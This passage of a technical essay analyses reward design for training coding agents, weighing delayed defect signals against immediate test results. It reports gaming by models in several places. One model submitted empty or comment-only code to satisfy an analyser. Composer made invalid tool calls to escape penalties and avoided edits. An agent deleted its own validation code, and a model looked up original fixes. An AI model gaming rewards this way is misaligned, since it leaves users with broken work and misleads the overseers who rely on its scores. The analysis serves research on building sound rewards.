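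Cursor does not report how much textual feedback contributed to its model, so the benefit of such feedback for rare defects is unknown. A wrong diagnosis would do more harm than a wrong penalty because it would teach a specific false lesson. Even a correct hint can be too broad. For example, an agent that learns to add time-zone conversions everywhere will make new mistakes in code that stores plain calendar dates. If a hint doesn't improve how the model handles dates, the model has nothing to learn from it.

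### Making rare events common

A developer who knows which tasks tend to produce defects can train on them more often. Let $d(x)$ be the natural frequency of task $x$ and $q(x)$ its frequency in training. Weighting each episode by the ratio keeps the average gradient the same:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{d(x)}{q(x)}\; R(\tau)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right].$$

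This is importance sampling, which is also how old episodes are corrected for. Here the ratio depends only on the choice of task, so it isn't a product of hundreds of per-step ratios.

Suppose one test-passing change in 20 comes from a risky task, where 40% of changes cause a defect, and the other tasks never produce any. If the developer draws half of the batch from risky tasks, the average defect rate rises from 2% to 20%. Each risky episode gets a weight of 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1, and each safe one a weight of 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9. With a separate baseline for each kind of task, the noise scale falls to a tenth of its original value.

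This gain depends on how well the developer can recognise risky tasks. Suppose a fifth of all defects come from tasks that look safe. Recognised risky tasks then make up 4% of changes instead of 5%, and the remaining 96% have a defect rate of 0.42%. Drawing half of the batch from the recognised risky tasks reduces the noise scale only by a factor of 1.6, because the few defects among the safe-looking tasks have nearly double weight and cause about 90% of the variance. Drawing a quarter of the batch from them works better but only halves the noise scale.

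The developer could leave out the weights and accept that training will concentrate on risky tasks. If every task in the batch had a 20% defect rate, the rarity factor would be 1.6 instead of 13. The label noise factor would be 2.5 instead of 4, because only about 7% of the blamed changes would be clean, instead of about half. The defect reward would then need about four times as many episodes as a test reward, instead of 53 times as many. Leaving out the weights makes sense if the same careful habits help on all tasks. If safe tasks have their own kinds of defects, the agent won't learn to avoid them.

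Oversampling changes already known to be defective saves much less. The developer still has to ship and watch all the changes to find the defective ones, so oversampling reduces only the computation used for updates.

Another option is to change the environment instead of the task. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) estimated how often a trained agent in a small grid game would fail to reach its goal, for example by entering lava. The agent failed in about 0.4% of episodes. The researchers let a program move the lava to cause more failures, then corrected the estimate using the ratio of each movement's true probability to its altered probability. This took 552 episodes on average, compared with 19,306 for ordinary sampling, a 35-fold reduction. The episodes were longer, so the number of time steps fell only about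 ninefold. The researchers only measured a fixed agent's failure rate and did not train the agent to avoid failures.

*FIRE* (Siew, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) did use the idea for training. Its agent decides where to place a mobile user's service and its backup in a network whose servers occasionally fail. During training in a simulator, servers fail more often than in reality, and weights correct for the difference. In simulations, this agent had lower costs than an ordinary one when servers failed.

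A coding agent's defects are different because the agent helps to cause them. A simulator can't make the agent write a faulty comparison, but it can supply the foreign records that expose one. If those records would naturally appear for one trap in five, the developer can make them appear every time and multiply the penalty by 0.2. That 0.2 is hard to estimate, since nobody knows how likely a retailer is to open a branch abroad.

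### Bringing the future into the episode

When a defect depends on something that normally happens months later, the developer can try to make it happen before the episode ends. The simplest way is to run hidden regression tests, which check behaviour that worked before the change and which the agent can't see while it works.

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, built such tests into the reward. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, on 1,000 repository tasks and 700 command-line tasks. Each repository task has tests of the requested behaviour and tests of existing behaviour. In about half of the tasks, the tests of existing behaviour include hidden ones by the task's author. The reward is

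$$R = \mathbf{1}\big[\text{every test of existing behaviour passes}\big]\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} F_j,$$

where $F_j$ is the result of the $j$th of $N$ checks on the requested behaviour and the bracket counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. An attempt that passes 3 of 12 checks scores 0.25. If it passes all 12 but breaks one of 100 existing behaviours, it scores 0. The agent therefore can't trade an old feature for a new one.

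Partial credit also reduces the number of silent groups, because the developer can rank attempts even when none of them passes every check.

After one pass through the tasks, the model improved on all six external benchmarks. Its score rose from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, from 67.4% to 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE, a benchmark unrelated to the Together AI training run of the same name. One task was to stop pages from shifting while they load. The original model did this partly by deleting two components that had to stay, while the trained model kept them and changed how they took effect.

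The paper's main results include no run without the regression gate, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from it. They suggest, though, that regressions are common enough to learn from. The original model failed 83 of its 113 attempts at DeepSWE tasks, and about 13 of those failures broke existing behaviour, which makes the regression rate 12% if no successful attempt did so. At that rate, the rarity factor is about 2.5. The penalty also arrives at the end of the episode, with no need to trace blame.

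A gate also produces label noise. If each of 100 tests wrongly fails once in 1,000 runs, the gate gives a score of zero to almost 10% of sound changes. Rerunning failed tests would remove most of these errors. Coverage is a bigger limitation, because a hidden test catches the retailer's fault only if its author thought of customers in other countries.

A gate also cannot create a signal where the agent almost never succeeds. In *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a coding agent small rewards for steps such as correctly formatted actions. When they added these to the final reward, the share of SWE-bench Verified attempts that the agent submitted fell from 47.6% to 1.4%. The agent could earn 0.1 for each well-formed action, so 30 of them outweighed the 2-point penalty for never submitting. When they gated the small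 rewards on the final result, submissions rose to 93.8%, but the agent still solved only 0.2% of the tasks, the same as before training.

Replaying a project's later maintenance could expose faults that no existing test covers. The developer starts from an old version of a repository, lets the agent make a change, and then runs the project's later tests or asks another agent to carry out the next few real tasks on the changed code. If those tests or tasks succeed with the project's original code but fail with the agent's, the agent gets a penalty. This removes the 90-day wait and much of the uncertainty about which change caused a fault.

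Running later tasks costs more than running later tests. Suppose the developer follows each test-passing change with ten attempts at later tasks, at 18 cents each. Even if these replays remove all label noise, training needs 1.3 million test-passing changes. The original attempts cost about \$0.5 million and the replays \$2.4 million, for a total of \$2.8 million. This is more than the central case's \$1.9 million, but training takes weeks instead of decades.

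Replay can fail a good solution if the project's next change calls a function by the name its developers chose and the agent chose a different one. The agent would then learn to guess what the developers wrote. It might also find traces of the project's later code on the machine. In a related exercise, Cursor removed features from real codebases and asked its model to rebuild them. In one case, the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct an outside library's interface.

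*Fault injection* creates the conditions that trigger a defect without going through the whole history that would normally lead to them. After the agent submits its change, a program might add records from several time zones, interrupt the nightly job halfway or upgrade a library. It can repeat these trials on every change, which makes defects quicker and easier to observe. But the agent learns to handle only the faults that the developer thought of. If every trial involves a disaster that is rare in practice, the agent will also learn to write needlessly defensive code, unless the developer scales the penalties to the real probabilities.

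### Replacing outcomes with static analysis

A static analyser examines code without running it and warns about known kinds of mistake. It can judge every attempt within seconds, so a reward based on its warnings involves no waiting and no tracing. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, tested this with a method called REAL. The reward for a program that runs is

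$$r = \alpha\,r_{\text{quality}} + (1-\alpha)\,r_{\text{function}},$$

where $r_{\text{quality}}$ is 1 if the analyser finds no problem and 0 otherwise, $r_{\text{function}}$ is the share of tests that pass, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. A program that doesn't run gets −1. For security, the analyser traces whether a user's input can reach a sensitive operation, such as a database query, without proper checks. For maintainability, it uses MyPy, a type checker for Python.

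The researchers trained models to write short programs, using each half of the reward alone and both together. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model on database tasks and a 0.5-billion-parameter model on general programming tasks.

| Reward | Database tasks: tests | Analyser | Both | Programming tasks: tests | Analyser | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 64.7% | 88.2% | 58.8% | 19.7% | 21.8% | 5.0% |
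| Tests only | 87.1% | 5.9% | 3.5% | 25.1% | 17.3% | 7.5% |
| Analyser only | 63.5% | 100% | 63.5% | 4.4% | 99.8% | 4.4% |
| Tests and analyser | 85.9% | 100% | 85.9% | 30.6% | 95.6% | 29.1% |

Training on tests alone made the database programs more likely to work but far less likely to pass the security check. Training on the analyser alone taught the smaller model to pass the analyser's checks while solving almost none of the tasks. In early experiments on another dataset, a model learned to submit empty code or only comments, which contain no detectable faults. Combining the two rewards avoided both failures.

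The analyser that supplied the reward also graded the result, so a score of 100% doesn't show that the programs are secure. A model may have learned to write secure code, or only code that passes the analyser. Grading with a second analyser not used in training would help to distinguish the two. The test results don't depend on the analyser, though, and they show that the combined reward did not reduce functional correctness.

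Static analysis would miss many latent defects. A type checker treats two dates from different time zones as the same type, so it would accept the retailer's comparison. If an analyser warned about the causes of 30% of latent defects, an agent that removed all of those causes would lower its defect rate only from 2% to 1.4%, still above the 1% target. The agent can also remove warnings without removing their causes, for example by labelling a value as "any type" so that MyPy stops checking it.

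A developer can combine several of these methods, but the savings don't multiply when two methods reduce the same factor. For instance, a predictor that penalises every trap adds little if fault injection already triggers every trap.

| Method | Cost factor it lowers | Error it brings in |
|---|---|---|
| Early prediction of test results | Cost per episode | The judge's preferences replace the test result |
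| Defect predictor | Delay and rarity | The agent learns to look safe to the predictor, which inherits errors from old labels |
| Return decomposition | Horizon | Poor predictions blame the wrong step |
| Hindsight comparison of steps | Horizon | Steps that look alike share credit even if only one is faulty |
| Textual feedback at the faulty turn | Horizon, and the need for importance weights | A wrong or overly broad hint teaches a new mistake |
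| Oversampling risky tasks, with weights | Rarity | None on average if the frequencies are right, but defects in safe-looking tasks add noise |
| Oversampling risky tasks, without weights | Rarity and label noise | The agent may neglect defects in ordinary tasks |
| Hidden regression tests | Delay, rarity and label noise | Untested behaviour doesn't count, and unreliable tests penalise sound changes |
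| Replayed maintenance | Delay and label noise, at a higher cost per episode | The reward favours code that resembles the project's own |
| Fault injection | Delay and rarity | The agent prepares only for the chosen faults and may become too defensive |
| Static analysis | Delay and rarity | The agent may satisfy the analyser without preventing defects |

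## Why developers may prefer immediate test results

Predictors, hidden tests and replayed maintenance can make a defect signal easier to obtain, but a developer still has to choose which reward to use for the next batch of episodes. With 102,400 attempts, as in the DeepSWE run, the developer could train on either a test-pass reward or a raw defect reward with the central case's label errors. For simplicity, this comparison ignores the 90-day wait.

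This comparison assumes, as the cost estimate does, that 200 updates with the test reward achieve as much as 100 noise-free ones. With the defect reward, 200 updates achieve only as much as 1.9 noise-free ones, because only about 256 changes per batch pass their tests and the noise scale is about 27,000. If the test reward shifts the log-odds as far as it did for DeepSWE, it raises the running example's pass rate from 50% to 71%, while the defect reward lowers the defect rate from 2% to 1.97%. Confirming that drop would take about 4.6 million test-passing changes per version, even with perfect labels.

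A defect can do far more harm than a successful change does good, so suppose one latent defect cancels the value of $c$ successful changes. Per 100 attempts, the test reward then adds the value of $21\,(1-0.02c)$ successful changes, and the defect reward adds $0.013c$. With $c = 10$, the test reward adds about 17 and the defect reward adds 0.13. The defect reward adds more only if $c$ is above about 48. At $c = 50$, the agent's defects cancel all the value of its work, so it would not be worth using.

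The comparison assumes that training on tests leaves the defect rate at 2%, but such training might raise it. In the static-analysis experiment, the database programs became far less secure when the model trained on tests alone. With $c = 10$, the benefit of the test reward would disappear if the defect rate rose to 4.4%.

The advantage also shrinks as the agent improves. If the agent already passes 95% of its tasks, failed tests are nearly as uninformative as defects, and the same budget raises the pass rate by only 1.2 points. With $c = 10$, the test reward is then about twice as valuable as the defect reward, rather than 130 times as valuable. But a developer can avoid this by finding harder tasks. Cursor reports that Composer 2.5 came to solve most of its training problems, so the company selected and created harder ones as training went on. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as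 for the previous model.

### Adding the two rewards together

The developer could also use both signals at once. Let $T$ be 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise, and let $Y$ be 1 if the change causes a latent defect. The combined reward is $R = T - wY$, where the weight $w$ sets the penalty for a defect. Its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \mathrm{Var}(T) + w^2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y) - 2w\,\mathrm{Cov}(T,Y).$$

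In the running example, half of all attempts pass and 1% of all attempts cause a defect, so the variance is $0.25 + 0.0099w^2 - 0.01w$. This noise affects all of every update, including the part that should teach the agent to pass tests.

The next table shows how the weight affects learning from each reward. It assumes that the labels are perfect and that different parameters control the habits that cause test failures and the habits that cause defects. The last two columns give the number of attempts needed for a given accuracy, as a multiple of the number needed with the test reward alone.

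| Weight $w$ | Variance of the combined reward | Attempts to learn to pass tests | Attempts to learn to avoid defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 650 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 2.2 | 47 |
| 10 | 1.14 | 7.1 | 30 |
| 25 | 6.19 | 99 | 26 |
| 50 | 24.5 | No signal | 26 |

With a weight of 1, the defect part of the gradient is about a 25th as long as the test part and much smaller than the noise from test results. A larger weight makes the defect part longer but also adds noise in proportion to $w^2$. Beyond a weight of about 10, increasing it further barely reduces the number of samples needed to learn from defects but quickly increases the number needed to learn from tests. The label errors in the central case would multiply the last column by about 4.

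At a weight of 50, a change that passes its tests earns $1 - 0.02 \times 50 = 0$ on average, the same as one that fails. With a larger weight, the agent would score better by failing its tests on purpose or submitting nothing.

If a developer considers a defect ten times as bad as a success is good and sets $w = 10$, progress on tests takes seven times as many attempts. A benchmark that only runs tests will show this slowdown but not the benefit. The developer also can't calculate the combined reward until the 90-day waiting window closes, so they can't use the test result until then either. Using the two rewards in separate updates would avoid both problems, but the defect updates would still need about 26 times as many attempts as the test updates.

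GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also cancel the effect of the weight a developer gives a penalty. If all eight attempts in a group pass and one receives a penalty, that attempt gets the same advantage whether the penalty was 0.01 or 10. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, explains that the team left out the division because it would give minor differences in behaviour a very large weight whenever all attempts are equally correct.

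Some experimental evidence suggests that mixing rewards can backfire. In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained two diffusion language models, which write a program by repeatedly filling in masked text instead of producing it word by word. The basic reward was the share of tests passed. The researchers then added five combinations of rewards for code that could be extracted from the answer, valid syntax, a good score from a static checker and similarity to a reference solution. They counted a problem as solved only if all three sampled programs passed every test.

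The model DiffuCoder solved 14.9% of the competitive programming problems in LiveCodeBench when trained with the test reward alone, and between 8.4% and 10.8% when trained with the combined rewards. Dream-Coder, the other model, solved 3.6% with the test reward alone and between 3.9% and 11.1% with the combinations. During training, the rewards for extraction and syntax rose quickly to their maximum while the test reward stayed low and noisy. Ouyang and colleagues call this "reward dominance", because the model can raise its total reward through extraction and syntax without writing more correct programs.

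Each setting had only one training run, so the exact differences are unreliable. The added rewards were also frequent and immediate, unlike a defect penalty. In a sum of test results and defect penalties, the test result would be the easier part and would dominate. Masud and colleagues warn about the same imbalance in their survey and recommend treating correctness as a constraint, so that other rewards can't make up for a failed check. They also recommend reporting how sensitive the results are to the reward weights.

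Results can be very sensitive to a single training setting. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen team trained a coding model to imitate recorded sessions and varied the weight of passages that users had disliked. Equal weights for all passages gave an average score of 41.8% on three SWE-bench benchmarks. A weight of 0.8 for disliked passages raised the score to 44.4%, but 0.5 lowered it to 35.1% and 0 gave 37.2%. The team could find the best weight by running benchmarks, but a developer using a defect reward would need thousands of shipped changes and a 90-day wait to compare two weights.

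### What published recipes reward

For resolving issues in real repositories, Masud and colleagues recommend test results as the primary reward whenever tests are available. They would use similarity, retrieval or preference scores only to make training cheaper or more stable.

*The Verification Horizon* gives a reason for this preference. A good reward has to be cheap enough to produce at scale, faithful to what the user wants, and robust when a stronger model tries to exploit it. The Qwen team says most methods achieve only two of these. Tests are scalable and fairly robust but cover little of what the user wants. A language model acting as judge is scalable and more faithful, but easier to exploit. Expert review is faithful and robust, but too slow and expensive to scale. The team doesn't consider defect records. These would be more faithful than tests in that they cover harm no test anticipated,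 but they scale poorly, and the label errors in the central case make them less faithful than they look.

Published training recipes mostly use immediate signals. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives the highest weight to a score that requires the agent to fix the bug without breaking existing behaviour, and gives partial credit to failed attempts that pass some of the tests. Composer 2's reward covers correctness, brevity and good engineering practice. Cursor added smaller rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for faults such as leaving to-do items unfinished. All of these scores, rewards and penalties are available soon after the attempt ends.

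Even a learned verifier may depend on tests. *SWE-Critix* (2026) trains a model to judge whether a coding agent's attempt succeeded, and rewards it with +1 if its verdict matches the test result and −1 if it doesn't. The trained model can judge an attempt without running the tests, but its reward doesn't account for faults that the tests miss.

The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) suggests that an agent could learn offline from a large collection of past bug reports, code changes and test outcomes, but it does not test this idea.

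### Cursor's training on real users' reactions

The nearest published case to a deployed defect reward is Cursor's "real-time" reinforcement learning, which uses reactions from people working in its code editor. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain that computers can be simulated very realistically, but users are much harder to simulate. Training on real sessions removes the need to simulate users. Cursor first used the method for Tab, its code-completion model, and then for its coding agent Composer.

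Each cycle has five steps:

1. Cursor serves the current version of the model to users and collects billions of tokens from their sessions.
2. Software in the editor records how users respond, and Cursor converts the responses into rewards.
3. Cursor calculates an update to all the model's weights.
4. It runs the new version on its test suites to check for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

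The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data comes from the version being trained. Jackson and colleagues say that the objective is still noisy and needs large batches, and that older data would make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour too far. Most sessions are short enough for users to react to a suggested edit within an hour. A 90-day defect label would take more than 2,000 times as long to arrive.

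In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, the share of dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. Cursor doesn't report the original rates, the number of users or confidence intervals, so it's hard to judge the size of the improvement.

An edit can contain a defect and still stay in the codebase. The retailer's faulty date comparison stayed for two months, and a reward based on persistence would have counted it as a success during that time. A user may also delete a sound edit after changing their mind.

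User reactions are also much more common than defects. In the Qwen team's collection of 535,737 labelled rounds of conversation, excluding the opening requests, users responded negatively in 20.0%, positively in 3.5% and neutrally in the rest. The higher frequency of negative responses lowers the rarity factor from 13 to 1.6. In the team's tests, a method that used this feedback to make disliked passages less likely and liked ones more likely scored 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, against 54.2% for plain imitation of the same sessions, and 28.1% against 14.8% on an internal benchmark.

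Composer also learned to exploit Cursor's reward. Cursor originally discarded sessions with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded session couldn't earn a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad examples. A defect reward that left out changes with unclear histories would create a similar incentive to make histories unclear.

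In the other exploit, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of the reward depended on its edits and it couldn't be penalized for code it didn't write. Asking is sometimes right, but the reward never penalized asking too often, and the share of responses containing edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. Giving defects a large weight in the reward would also discourage edits, because an agent can avoid causing defects by never shipping a change.

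Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a benchmark, so they eventually complain about an exploit and developers can act on the complaint. Developers can make that correction quickly when training cycles last five hours. With a 90-day window, an agent that had learned to avoid difficult edits might look better on the defect record for months, unless the developer also tracked how much useful work it did.

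Cursor expects agents to work longer in the background, with users returning every few hours or less often. It says feedback will then be rarer but clearer, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. The company is adapting its training to such feedback. This is a step towards training on later outcomes, but a user who judges the result after a few hours still can't see a fault that takes months to surface.

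### What test rewards may leave untaught

If an agent learns only from immediate tests, its changes might pass them but make later work harder. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, tested for this effect with a paired experiment. They built 100 sequences of three real maintenance tasks from 50 Python repositories. An agent attempted each of the two later tasks twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from its own. Everything else stayed the same, so the average difference measures how much harder the later tasks were when the agent built on its own changes instead of the developers'.

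The researchers tested five coding systems, each with two language models, for a total of 1,996 paired tasks. Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they started from their own code (95% interval 4.1 to 7.2), and all ten combinations of system and model did worse. On the first task, where both versions started from identical code, the own-code runs did 1.8 points better, so random variation between runs doesn't explain the loss. The gap grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third.

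The gap widened to 14.0 points when a task counted as solved only if the tests from earlier tasks also passed. The cause could be *code debt* (code that works but is harder to build on) or inherited failures (earlier tests that the starting code already failed). The table separates the two using this stricter measure.

| Agent's own starting code | Paired tasks | Solved from developers' code | Solved from agent's code | Difference in points (95% interval) |
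|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 (−16.1 to −11.9) |
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 (−24.5 to −19.3) |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 (−0.9 to +5.5) |
| Passes earlier tests, and next task not already solved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 (−0.5 to +6.1) |

In 68% of cases, the agent's code already failed earlier tests, and later attempts almost never fixed it. Part of the 21.9-point loss is automatic, because the stricter measure counts an old failure against the new task. But agents also solved the new task itself 7.6 points less often when their code already failed earlier tests.

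When the agent's code passed all earlier tests, the disadvantage disappeared. The interval in the last row excludes a loss of more than half a point. This is evidence against the worry that test-trained agents write code that passes but is generally harder to maintain. Pan and colleagues also measured six properties of the earlier changes, such as size and complexity, and none clearly predicted when a change would hinder the next task.

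Most of the inherited failures aren't latent defects in the sense used here. In many cases, the agent had failed an earlier task and the sequence continued from its broken code. A test-pass reward would penalise that failure if the training environment included the relevant tests. But the agents in the study couldn't see those tests, and in a real project without them, the same fault could go unnoticed and become a latent defect.

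One case from the study fully meets the definition of a latent defect. An agent had to make a scheduling library called `parse_crontab` work with Python 3. The original developers defined some replacement names once for the whole module, while the agent changed only the places that the task exercised. Its change passed the hidden tests for that task and the next one, but later code from the project's history relied on the module-wide names. When the agent then had to add support for Sunday at the end of a weekday range, 8 of 10 tests failed in code unrelated to the request because the names didn't exist.

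The study is too small to show how common such cases are. If each starting point in the last row contained one earlier change with a 2% defect rate, about 12 of the 619 would be faulty, or about twice as many if each contained two such changes. Many of those faults wouldn't affect the next task. The repositories were also small, with a median of 1,744 lines of Python, and a sequence of three tasks leaves little time for a slow-developing fault to appear. The researchers also didn't train agents under different rewards, so the results can't show that a defect reward would have prevented the `parse_crontab` failure.

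### Other explanations

None of these recipes and reports describes a developer that tried a defect reward and then dropped it. The claim that developers avoid it because of noise, cost and delay is therefore an inference from their incentives and published methods. Companies don't publish everything they try, and other explanations fit the same evidence.

One possible reason is that developers can't get data on later defects. Cursor can see through its editor whether an edit survives, but a report explaining, for example, why a customer's addresses disappeared is probably in that customer's own issue tracker. Customers may refuse to share these records because they can contain trade secrets and personal information. The Qwen team took its feedback data from senior engineers inside the company, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. The team's 125,528 recorded sessions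 wouldn't have been enough for a defect reward anyway. Even if every session had produced a test-passing change with a known later history, the central case would require 43 times as many such changes.

Developers may also fear that agents would exploit a defect reward, but that risk alone can't explain why they prefer tests, because agents exploit test rewards too. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Code Repair* (2025), longer training raised the success rate to 65%, but the agent achieved this by removing the code that validated its work. *LEGO-RL* (2026) lists six ways the test-based score stopped reflecting the agent's work, some caused by the agent and others by faults in the environment.

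The speed with which developers can correct exploits may explain more of this preference. On three SWE-bench benchmarks, the Qwen team found that its model passed the tests while using a suspicious shortcut, such as looking up the original fix, in 28.6% of attempts. After the team trained the model with a monitor that penalised these shortcuts, that share fell to 0.6%, and the share of attempts that passed without a shortcut rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. The monitor reads the log of each attempt, and the developers update its rules throughout training. If the reward came from defect records, they could find an exploit only by comparing those records with what later happened to the software.

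Finally, developers may believe that better tests will catch most of the defects that matter. Cursor's investment in synthetic tasks and KAT-Coder's check for regressions would both fit that view. Pan and colleagues' result partly supports it, since almost all the measurable harm to later work came from failures that tests could detect. The `parse_crontab` change is a counterexample, because it passed two rounds of hidden tests before causing trouble. Cursor also plans to learn from rarer feedback, which suggests it doesn't expect tests to be enough.
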